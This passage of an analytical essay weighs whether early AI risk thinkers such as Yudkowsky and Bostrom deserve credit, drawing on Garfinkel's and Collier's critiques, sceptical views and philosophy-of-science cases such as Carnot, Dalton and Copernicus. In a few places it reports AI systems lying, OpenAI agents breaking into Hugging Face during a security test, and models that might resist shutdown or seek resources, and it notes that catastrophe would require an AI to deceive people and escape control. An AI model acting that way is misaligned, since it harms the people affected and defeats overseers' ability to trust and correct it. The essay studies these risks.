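After a long argument in the comments, Garfinkel explained how he had arrived at the list. Some years earlier, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions, and came to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He planned to say so in the post, then realized he could not show that his examples were representative. He also conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim about deference, because he had not weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject and his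 part in inventing the arguments.

These concessions matter because without a count of all the predictions, including the successful ones, nobody can work out how often Yudkowsky was right or compare him with other people. But Garfinkel was also answering a claim he kept hearing, that Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good, and a few serious failures are enough to cast doubt on that.

Many commenters objected to using such old material. One compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly high-school essay, the kind any thoughtful person could find in a drawer. Garfinkel answered that few people of about twenty conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organization to deal with it and spend years working on it. The prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky was making about AI in 2022. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky deserved credit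 for acting on an unusual belief, and that holding one without acting on it would have been worse.

Yudkowsky's youth is a reasonable excuse for the nanotechnology prediction, since someone's judgement at twenty is weak evidence about their judgement at thirty-five. One commenter also correctly noted that the two clearest failures come from the same early period and so cannot establish a lifelong pattern. But youth does not excuse the theories of 2005 or his position in the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, when he still expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to set off an intelligence explosion.

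Yudkowsky has also disowned his early work. On his personal website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and Garfinkel mentions a blanket disavowal of everything before 2003. But Garfinkel complains that when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he took so long to become afraid of AI. Garfinkel had found nothing about what Yudkowsky had learned from his failed forecasts.

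That complaint is a little too strong. In a 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky made fun of his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had predicted a superhuman AI in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. His excuse was that almost nobody put probability distributions on such forecasts in 1999. But he already knew the method. He had written in his plan, drafted in 1999 and 2000, that beliefs should take the form of "curves and probabilities", and his message of October 2001 contained such a curve, though it was far too narrow.

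Yudkowsky seems to have learned to be careful about dates. By 2006 he was refusing to give narrow confidence intervals, and he later called naming particular years a harmful habit. But he became more confident about the outcome. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky remembers putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was close to certain.

### Overconfidence

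Garfinkel thinks even 50 percent was more than the arguments could support at the time, because they had important gaps. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages, which he still considered extremely high. He also thinks Yudkowsky was too confident in a sudden takeoff that needs little computing power and in the coherence arguments, though he later said he might drop the coherence example.

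These charges are harder to settle than the failed predictions, because calling someone overconfident about an open question requires taking some view of that question. A reader who finds the early arguments convincing will think Yudkowsky's confidence was justified, as several commenters did. Garfinkel acknowledges this and tells readers who find his criticisms unfair to disregard them.

Even so, some of Yudkowsky's strongest defenders accepted the general point. One thought he had been the best person in the world to listen to about advanced AI between about 2004 and 2014, though they added that Bostrom was probably slightly better. The same commenter considered Yudkowsky "pretty overconfident", then and now, and recommended moving one's own estimates towards his without adopting them.

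Someone who agrees with the early thinkers that AI is a priority still needs to know whether the risk is closer to 5 percent or 99 percent when deciding what to work on. One commenter gave the example of preventing pandemics that could end humanity. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing such a pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000, so the work is worth one ten-thousandth of what it would be without the danger from AI. If the risk from AI is below 50 percent, the work loses less than half its value.

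### Counting the failed warnings

A more general objection is that someone who issues enough dramatic warnings will eventually be right about one of them. Suppose a person warns about five technologies, and each warning has an independent 10 percent chance of coming true, regardless of the person's insight. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The effect is stronger in a large group. If a hundred people each make one warning with an independent 5 percent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Anyone whose warning comes true will then seem to have had special insight, unless people also remember the warnings that failed.

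Garfinkel writes that one way to be early is to be excessively confident, because an overconfident person reaches a conclusion before the evidence for it exists. People should therefore not assume that whoever first took an idea seriously is the best judge of it now. In his example, the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, when others were dismissive, is not automatically the most reliable guide to whether it is true. A pioneer may also be attached to the idea, while someone who was dismissive at first and later changed their mind has given at least some evidence of being open-minded.

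A simple way to score forecasters is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Someone who gives two dramatic warnings a 90 percent chance each, and is right about one, scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A sceptic who gives both 10 percent also scores 0.09, and someone who gives both 50 percent scores 0.25. The person who gave the warnings therefore does no better than the sceptic, although people are likely to remember the warning that came true.

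The objection has less force against Yudkowsky than it would seem from these numbers. He issued two warnings of this kind, one about nanotechnology and one about AI, and spent many years developing arguments for the second, which someone guessing at random would not have done. The objection is more troubling when applied to large groups, because the Extropians made many confident forecasts about many technologies, and people study the one about AI today because AI became important.

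The priority also has a good defense, because on Bostrom's reasoning it needs only a moderately small probability of catastrophe. Someone who said that nanotechnology and AI each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that both deserved attention, would not be proved wrong if one of them never became dangerous. This defense does not cover Yudkowsky's more confident forecasts.

This criticism generally applies less to Bostrom. Garfinkel's clearest examples are all Yudkowsky's, and Bostrom was much vaguer about dates. Bostrom also seems to have understood part of the danger before Yudkowsky did. On the Extropian mailing list in December 1998, Yudkowsky argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent and have no motivation to act morally. Yudkowsky's failures are therefore a poor reason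 to give the whole group little credit.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made the most ambitious defence of Yudkowsky himself. Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that other people in the field have cleaner records mainly because they made no big claims, partly because they lacked the early insights. He thought deference was mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously. So many people had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years that Ngo considered this better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

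Garfinkel replied that Ngo was answering a different question. He agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but denied that this made his probabilities unusually reliable. He also didn't think Yudkowsky's influence was relevant. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written everything but published none of it, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his beliefs would be just as accurate. A commenter objected that in this scenario Yudkowsky would no longer have shown that he knew which ideas were important enough to publish.

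The objection is fair. Ngo's defence shows that Yudkowsky picked out a neglected question that turned out to matter, and he deserves credit for that even if many of his answers were wrong. But it gives no reason to trust his estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

### The same story about a different technology

A later criticism concerns how Yudkowsky reacted to deep learning. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier, who worries about superintelligent AI herself, reviewed it for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (2025).

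Collier complains that the design of AI systems, their training and what it takes to improve them are all completely different from what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". She credits him for admitting that he was wrong to doubt neural networks. But the book answers five objections to the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, such as that it might trade with people or keep them as pets, and she points out that Yudkowsky had already given all five answers by 2008.

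Collier's sharpest example is the claim that developers grow AIs rather than craft them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because nobody writes a neural network's values by hand, people should expect those values to be strange. Collier notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AIs. By the rules of probability, if learning that AIs are grown is a reason to expect strange values, then learning that they are crafted would have to be a reason to think strange values less likely. Someone who is equally confident in both cases is not using the evidence about how AIs are made.

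A defender of the book answered that Yudkowsky's view had changed. His older worries were that an AI might alter its goals as it learned to think better, and that an imperfect search through possible hypotheses might bias it systematically. Enough understanding and careful design could in principle have solved those problems, and MIRI spent years looking for such designs. Deep learning left those problems in place and added another, because developers shape a network's goals only indirectly through training. On this account, Yudkowsky became more pessimistic as deep learning succeeded, which fits his move from around 50 percent to near certainty.

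This reply is effective against the claim that nothing has changed, but less effective against Collier's other charge, that Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about present systems when these help their case and abstract reasoning when the facts don't help. For instance, they describe an early Microsoft chatbot's jealous outbursts as a sign of how strangely AIs can turn out. She objects that they never mention how rare such overt hostility has since become.

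Collier also treated a fast takeoff as essential to the book's argument. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms (2025) denied this and pointed out that the AI in the book's scenario cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. In a comment, Collier accepted that her wording had been too extreme, but maintained that the scenario needs a radical break between the first general AI and the systems before it.

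Those who credit the core of the model have a simpler answer to her main complaint, which is that if the danger comes from capability, the story should still hold when the technology changes. That position is consistent, but it weakens Yudkowsky's reputation as a forecaster, because if he would have told much the same story about hand-written programs, the success of neural networks is not evidence that the story is true.

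## The case that the conclusion itself is unconfirmed

Garfinkel and Collier dispute Yudkowsky's reliability and reasoning, but both take the danger from AI seriously. Other critics also doubt the conclusion. They accept that AI has become important and that many people now fear it, but deny that either fact shows a threat to humanity's survival. If they are right, it is too soon to credit the early AI risk thinkers with choosing the right priority, however well or badly they argued for it.

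### Public concern and confirmed risk

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of fear about AI each year since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a pause in training giant models. The wave of September 2026 followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". That same month, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha blames both the panic and the hype on misleading words that distort how people understand computer systems.

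This alarm is strong evidence that AI could end humanity only if people would be much less likely to feel it in a world where AI couldn't. The difference is probably small, because fluent chatbots, a few accidents and well-organized campaigners would frighten people either way.

The expressions of concern also aren't independent of one another. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety had gathered experts' signatures for it, and that September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament. Her speech mattered politically but added no evidence. The signatures of people who know the technology well, such as Hinton and Bengio, count for more as evidence, though Bengio had taken part of the argument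 from Russell.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two databases in September 2024. Almost none discussed the chips, data, investment and politics that AI depends on. The reviewers conclude that nobody can prove or disprove existential risk scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. This is a fair warning against treating calculated probabilities of doom as measurements, but it applies equally to the forecast that AI will stay under control, which is also a claim about machines nobody has built yet.

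Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They trace the debate to 1990s science fiction, above all Vinge's, and call it a scandal that this "dream of the '90s" still shapes it. Their history leaves out Turing and Good, who made the argument decades earlier. An idea can also be true even if a novelist popularized it.

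### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares the argument of Good and Bostrom with the record from 2023 to 2025. He finds no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness, and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. Sixty years after Good's paper, he counts "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion.

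He says that self-improvement experiments produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people, not models, devised every major design advance. He also argues that progress is getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

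The test scores are poor evidence because they cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of progress with no sudden acceleration, but he used a known formula to convert growth in computing power into a predicted error rate rather than plotting measured results. Such a curve would look smooth even if models had begun to find better training methods by themselves.

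Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weak evidence against the theory. Good predicted what would happen once a machine could design machines better than people can, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close. Suppose someone gives the theory a 10 percent chance of being true and thinks that, if it is true, an explosion had a 5 percent chance of happening by the end of 2025. Seeing no explosion by then lowers the 10 percent to 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9), or about 9.5 percent.

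The same observation counts heavily against a theory that predicted early dates. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast put only about 5 percent of its probability on the years after 2020. Someone who gave that version a 10 percent chance should now give it 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about half a percent. El Louadi's argument is therefore strong against Yudkowsky's early forecasts but weak against Bostrom's, which allowed for much later dates.

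El Louadi concedes that data ending in 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration, and he was right to. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. El Louadi's view that progress depends entirely on human effort is therefore out of date, although this is not yet the intelligence explosion Good described.

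His other main claim is that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses, surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. This is a reasonable worry about policy, since attention is limited, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

### Transformation at the speed of institutions

A stronger sceptical position accepts that AI will be very capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

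Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want to know whether institutions can make testing faster, and complain that people at both extremes ignore such questions. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and so, to the authors' surprise, do some of the industry's strongest critics.

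They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want to measure it. They think AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, which is sensible because a result like this can go out of date within months.

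Their argument is more convincing about benefits than about harms. A drug company has to wait for a regulator, but someone releasing an engineered virus does not, and neither does an AI acting against its instructions. Material shortages would still slow an attack, as would people's ability to notice and respond. The argument therefore counts more against a fast takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage than against the possibility of catastrophe.

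Kapoor and colleagues also come close to accepting the priority. They are founding a research organization to help society adapt to AI, and they want a broad set of defences against its risks. Alignment is one part of that set, but they put society's resilience at the centre and consider it the most neglected part. If they are right, AI belongs among humanity's first concerns, but largely for reasons the early thinkers did not give.

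### What could count against the priority

A risk priority can be correct even if the disaster never happens, because it is a judgement about expected harm. Bareis and colleagues give the usual formula, the size of the loss times its probability. If AI has a 2 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is 160 million lives, compared with 800,000 if the chance is 0.01 percent.

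Someone who puts the risk of human extinction at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 0.01 percent both expect humanity to survive. Survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.02, because the two estimates give it probabilities of 98 and 99.99 percent. It is even weaker evidence if people took the warning seriously and prevented the disaster. Public alarm cannot settle the matter either, since it may not match the size of the risk.

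This makes the priority hard to refute, which should worry its defenders as well as its critics. The problem is worst for defenders who rely on Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives, because with stakes that large, hardly any evidence could lower the probability enough to change the priority. It is less serious for those who claim only a moderately small probability of catastrophe, because people can test the beliefs behind that probability.

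Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide some evidence about those beliefs in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired different speakers' optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. The speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about values or present facts.

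For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. But they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear, as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but evidence could narrow these disagreements.

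If AI came to do most of the research at leading companies and progress hardly sped up, an intelligence explosion would look much less likely. Evidence that more capable models misbehave less, even when they see no sign of being watched, would suggest the alignment problem is easier than the early thinkers feared. El Louadi says catastrophic failure rates have already fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but he cites no measurements. A long series of serious failures that people contained and repaired would support LeCun's view. No single result would rule out the risk, but together they could lower someone's estimate of it from 2 percent to 0.01 percent, and other dangers might then deserve more attention.

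### Whether the warnings fulfilled themselves

The early thinkers may have helped bring about the importance they predicted. *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (Salon, 2024) accuses those who warn of extinction of doing their best to accelerate the technology. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) makes the case in detail. Landau-Taylor is hostile to the movement and sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, but other accounts support several of his facts.

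The link to DeepMind is the best documented. Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind. Business Insider, citing The New York Times, describes a party at Thiel's home where Hassabis used a point about chess to get Thiel's attention, and says Thiel eventually invested about $2.25 million. Landau-Taylor also calls Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the movement, a "critical early investor". That seems too strong, because Tallinn says his fund joined only after the first round and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

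The influence on OpenAI is harder to establish. Landau-Taylor says Yudkowsky's arguments inspired its founders, and that the more immediate inspiration was the conference behind the 2015 open letter on AI safety. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the letter and co-founded OpenAI months later. Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and gave OpenAI about $38 million while it was a non-profit, according to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026).

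Musk emphasizes a different motive. He told The Economist that he backed OpenAI to counter Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). The two motives are compatible, since someone who thinks AI could threaten humanity has more reason to care who controls it. DeepMind, which had found backing at Yudkowsky's conference, also became part of the dominance that worried Musk when Google bought it in 2014.

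Landau-Taylor adds that Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and that Dario and Daniela Amodei cited ideas about alignment when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk now cites that split as evidence that he sped up the race he had hoped to slow.

These links reduce the credit for foresight only a little. Belief alone cannot make a technology work, whereas a prediction that a bank will fail can come true by starting a run on it, and so may show no insight into the bank's finances. Yudkowsky's warnings about nanotechnology were just as urgent, and the machines he feared never arrived. His circle's money and recruits probably sped up the arrival of systems that neural networks and cheaper computing were making possible anyway. The links are a stronger reason to doubt that AI leaders' talk of extinction confirms the early warnings, because some of those leaders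 had learned the argument from the people who gave the warnings.

Credit for good effects is harder to defend, because by the early thinkers' own reasoning, a faster race leaves less time to solve the alignment problem. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up the research. He says both found it entirely plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks. If he remembers correctly, they foresaw the danger of their strategy and went ahead without a good answer to it. How much harm they did depends on how fast Google and others would have moved without them, which nobody knows.

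Landau-Taylor expected the same of governments. He thought they would respond to talk of all-powerful AI by developing it for military use. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, later blamed doomsday predictions for government attempts to seize the technology, although he wants society to work much harder on AI safety. Trump's speech about winning "super intelligence" fits their fear, but it doesn't show where he got the idea.

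### Dangers that have already appeared

Defenders of the priority reply that current systems already show several of the dangers the early thinkers predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, told The New York Times, in an interview that Prospect quotes, "We're catching our AIs lying". In another example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

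The incident also counts against an older reason for dismissing the danger. *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a sceptical 2024 retrospective on Bostrom's book in Quillette, calls ChatGPT a "zombie librarian", useful but harmless, and argues that goal-seeking programs are implausible because code contains nothing equivalent to desire. Whether or not anything in OpenAI's models resembles desire, they broke into another company's systems.

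Such cases are better evidence that AI is dangerous than that it could end humanity. An AI that caused a catastrophe would probably have to deceive people and escape their control, so examples of both should raise anyone's estimate of the risk. But the damage so far has been limited, and people have recovered from it. LeCun expects this to remain true of more capable systems, while Yampolskiy does not.

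## When a flawed theory earns credit for a true result

If AI should be one of humanity's top priorities, but the early AI risk thinkers were wrong about much of how engineers would build it, whether they deserve credit depends on what credit requires. Garfinkel wants evidence that a forecaster is reliable, while Ngo is satisfied that Yudkowsky picked out the right question. Philosophers and historians have long had a similar argument about scientists who reached true results from false theories.

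### True beliefs and luck

Someone crosses a town square, sees that the clock on the tower reads noon, and believes it is noon. The clock stopped some time ago, but it happens to be noon. The belief is true, and the person had a good reason for it, since town clocks are usually right. Yet most philosophers would deny that the person knows the time. This version of the story comes from *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), a draft chapter by the philosopher of science John Norton, who adapted it from Bertrand Russell. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used similar stories, now called Gettier cases, to attack the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

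Epistemic luck means holding a belief that is true, although one's evidence or method gave no adequate reason to expect it to be. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock is lucky in this way, even if they have no way of knowing that the clock has stopped.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues against crediting predictions that come true through such luck. The author imagines predicting victory in a fencing bout to fifteen touches, losing fourteen touches in a row, and winning only because the referee disqualifies the opponent for brutality. The author gives this prediction no credit, and refuses even partial credit in a more favorable version, where the predicted winner has scored fourteen touches in a row when the opponent throws a mask across the hall and the referee ends the bout. The author instead recommends that forecasters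 split the prediction into parts, such as scoring more points and winning the bout, and check each one.

A commenter gave a better answer, which was to judge the prediction by how likely the victory was. The result is only weak evidence of that. Fourteen touches in a row show that the fencer was much stronger, so the prediction was good however the bout ended. The commenter added that people can judge a forecaster's probabilities by what the forecaster knew, and their diligence by what a reasonable search would have found.

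A risk priority is a judgement about likelihood and stakes, so credit for it should depend on the evidence available at the time. The early thinkers were lucky only if the evidence before 2015 gave no adequate reason for concern and deep learning happened to supply one later. Someone could find Yudkowsky's concern reasonable, given what he knew in 2006, and still blame him for dismissing neural networks too quickly.

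### Carnot's engines and Dalton's atoms

Norton (2026), in *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress*, argues that cases like the stopped clock are common in science and do no harm there. Historians have no independent way to know which beliefs are true, so he uses the next stage of a science to judge the one before. Nobody can calculate the odds that a physicist's theory would succeed by luck, so he looks at what else the same methods produced. A discovery is Gettier-like if later scientists accept the result but consider the method unreliable for reaching it, usually because it also led to many false results. The true result survives because some part of the method, which nobody could identify at the time, happened to agree with the later science. Norton calls this part the "unanticipated saving factor".

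The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. He argued that no engine can get more work out of a given quantity of heat than a reversible one, an ideal engine that could run equally well backwards. The limit depends only on the temperatures of the hot source and the cold sink, whether the engine runs on steam or air. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*c and *T*h are the absolute temperatures of the sink and the source. An engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40 percent, of its heat into work.

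Carnot believed that heat was caloric, a substance that nothing can create or destroy. He thought caloric produced work by passing from hot to cold, as water drives a mill by falling, and that none of it was used up. If 100 units of heat enter the ideal engine in the example, Carnot's theory implies that 100 units come out. In fact, 40 become work and 60 come out as heat.

Norton finds that Carnot's result survived because his general principles do not depend on the details he got wrong, and because one of his mistakes helped him. Someone who knew that engines turn heat into work would naturally suppose that the best engine turns all of it into work and needs no cold sink. Carnot thought the caloric had to go somewhere, so he included the sink, which every heat engine needs.

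In 1808, the English chemist John Dalton proposed that each element consists of its own kind of atom and that these atoms combine to form compounds. Chemists still build on this idea, but Dalton was wrong about most of the details. He thought that atoms were surrounded by caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, and that they were stacked in a gas like a pile of shot. He did not realize that the atoms in hydrogen and oxygen gas come in pairs. He also assumed that elements combine in the simplest possible ratio, so he took water to be HO instead of H₂O.

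That mistake also makes the atomic weights wrong. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If its formula were HO, an oxygen atom would be eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, but it is about sixteen times as heavy. Chemists took half a century to work out the correct weights and formulae.

Norton thinks Dalton succeeded because of timing. People had proposed atoms since antiquity but made no progress. Once Antoine Lavoisier had identified the chemical elements, around 1790, the first chemist to say that they consisted of atoms was bound to succeed, however bad his other ideas were.

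Norton concludes that such discoverers deserve the credit scientists give them, because they worked responsibly with the best methods they had and something about those methods was right. This is convincing for Carnot, whose reasoning led him to a general law that nobody had suspected. It is less convincing for Dalton, because if any chemist who proposed atoms then would have succeeded, the timing explains more of his success than his reasoning does. Norton also chose his seven cases from famous discoveries. A list of false theories that led nowhere would be far longer, and many of the people who held them worked just as responsibly.

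Each of these saving factors may have a counterpart in the early case for worrying about AI. The claim that a capable machine with the wrong goal is dangerous may hold however engineers build the machine, just as Carnot's limit holds whatever heat is. Whether it does depends on which parts of the argument the claim rests on.

The early thinkers' false picture of AI may also have made the danger easier to see, as Carnot's mistaken belief in caloric led him to recognize that a heat engine needs a cold sink. They imagined a machine with one explicit goal, and anyone who imagines such a machine soon has to ask what happens if the goal is slightly wrong. Researchers who worked on real neural networks, as Bengio did, had much less reason to ask this while their systems were so weak.

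The early thinkers would deserve the least credit for their timing. They wrote shortly before computing power became cheap enough for neural networks to succeed, but Yudkowsky did not see computing power as the bottleneck.

Another of Norton's cases is less encouraging for the early AI risk thinkers. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom combined old and new physics inconsistently, and most of its results were false. The model was right that electrons in atoms have stable energy levels with gaps between them, and these results lasted because they reflected the separate lines physicists had already measured in the light that atoms give off. Before 2015 nobody had comparable measurements of how very capable machines behave, so the early thinkers had to rely much more on argument.

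### Whether the Copernicans had good reasons

Norton accepts that his discoverers' evidence was flawed and gives them credit anyway. A different defence is to show that the evidence was better than it looks.

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published his theory that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Many historians and philosophers think his early followers, including Johannes Kepler and Galileo Galilei, were "right for the wrong reasons". Around 1600, astronomers could also derive every major observation from a system with the Earth at rest, such as Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Astronomers could not decide between the systems on simplicity, because Copernicus still needed epicycles, small extra circles added to a planet's path to fit the observations. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought the greater harmony of Copernicus's system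 could appeal only to a small and perhaps irrational group of astronomers.

Vincenzo Crupi, a philosopher at the University of Turin, disagrees in his chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). He revives a 1975 argument by Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar that already known facts supported Copernicus much more than his rivals. The argument relies on use-novel prediction, in which a theory fits evidence that nobody used to build it, even if the evidence is old.

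Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists to show why it might matter whether a theory predicted a result or was adjusted to fit it. The first predicts a result and then confirms it. The second collects some evidence and alters her theory to fit. The third does the same in secret, then announces the result as a prediction. Most people feel that the third scientist is claiming more support than she has, which makes sense only if successful prediction supports a theory more than adjusting the theory afterwards does.

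Historians can rarely be sure what a scientist had in mind, so Crupi defines the idea by logic. A fact *F* strongly supports a theory *T* under these conditions:

- *F* follows from *T* together with some other observed facts, *E*.
- *F* does not follow from *T* alone.
- *E* and *F* are logically independent.

He applies this test to the core of each theory, before astronomers add the details that make it fit.

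Mercury passes the Sun in the sky more often than Venus does, and neither planet ever appears opposite the Sun. If the planets circle the Sun, as Copernicus held, and the nearer ones complete their orbits sooner, then both must lie inside the Earth's orbit, with Mercury innermost. Mercury should therefore also appear to reverse direction more often than Venus, which it does. An astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre can reproduce this by adjusting the epicycles, but an Earth-centred system does not itself require it. Crupi lists nine facts that support Copernicus in this way.

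The astronomer Christopher Clavius argued in 1581 that a man as ingenious as Copernicus could always derive true appearances from false assumptions. Crupi replies that ingenuity explains how someone makes a theory fit the facts, but not why its core ideas connect facts that had seemed unrelated. Kepler also valued these connections, writing in 1596 that a Copernican could infer one phenomenon from another.

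Crupi's argument is much stronger against the ancient system, in which everything circles the Earth, than against Tycho's. If the core of Tycho's system is that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, the planets move relative to the Earth just as they do in Copernicus's system, so many of the same facts follow. Crupi avoids this problem by treating Tycho's system as a variant of the ancient one.

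Use-novelty is a fair test of the early AI risk thinkers, because they wrote before anyone had built the systems they now seem to describe. Omohundro derived his "drives" by reasoning about goal-seeking agents, without any data from language models. If such models seek resources or resist being switched off, that evidence is use-novel. But it favours his theory only if other explanations predict it less well. One rival explanation is that the models learned this behaviour from text written by people, who mostly want to stay alive.

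Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs will have strange values because developers grow them does worse on this test. They added the claim after deep learning had succeeded, so it cannot count as a prediction of that success. The early model did not predict the rise of large neural networks either.

Crupi raises a problem for his own view. Aristarchus, a Greek astronomer of the third century BC, had already proposed that the Earth circles the Sun, and the nine facts were known in his time. If they supported Copernicus's theory, they also supported Aristarchus's, yet historians generally think other ancient astronomers paid little attention to him. Either the evidence was weaker than Crupi believes, or competent astronomers failed to follow it.

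Crupi prefers to question the history. Lucio Russo, a physicist and historian, argues that leading Greek astronomers did take up Aristarchus's theory, but that their writings have not survived. Among his clues is a passage in which the Roman writer Seneca reports that planets only appear to move backwards, as a ship under full sail can seem to stand still. Crupi admits that this is far from the mainstream view. Another historian, Carman, resolves the problem differently, arguing that Aristarchus's theory was not really the same as Copernicus's.

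If the early argument for AI risk was good in 2009, we need to explain why most of the researchers at the Asilomar meeting were sceptical. More experts may have taken it seriously than people remember, as Alexander's list of names suggests. The argument that convinces experts now may also differ from the one they rejected then, since Bengio's reasons come from neural networks. Or they may have neglected a good argument because the danger seemed far off, which is how Bengio describes his own reaction. His testimony makes this last explanation plausible, but he is someone who changed his mind. Rejection by those who understood the argument is still some evidence that it was weak.

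### Working posits

A successful prediction may depend on only a few parts of a theory. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos hold that the success supports only the working posits, the parts that scientists used to derive the prediction. Kitcher calls the others "idle wheels". For instance, nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible ether. If they did not need the ether to derive their successful predictions, its non-existence does not count against the rest of their theory.

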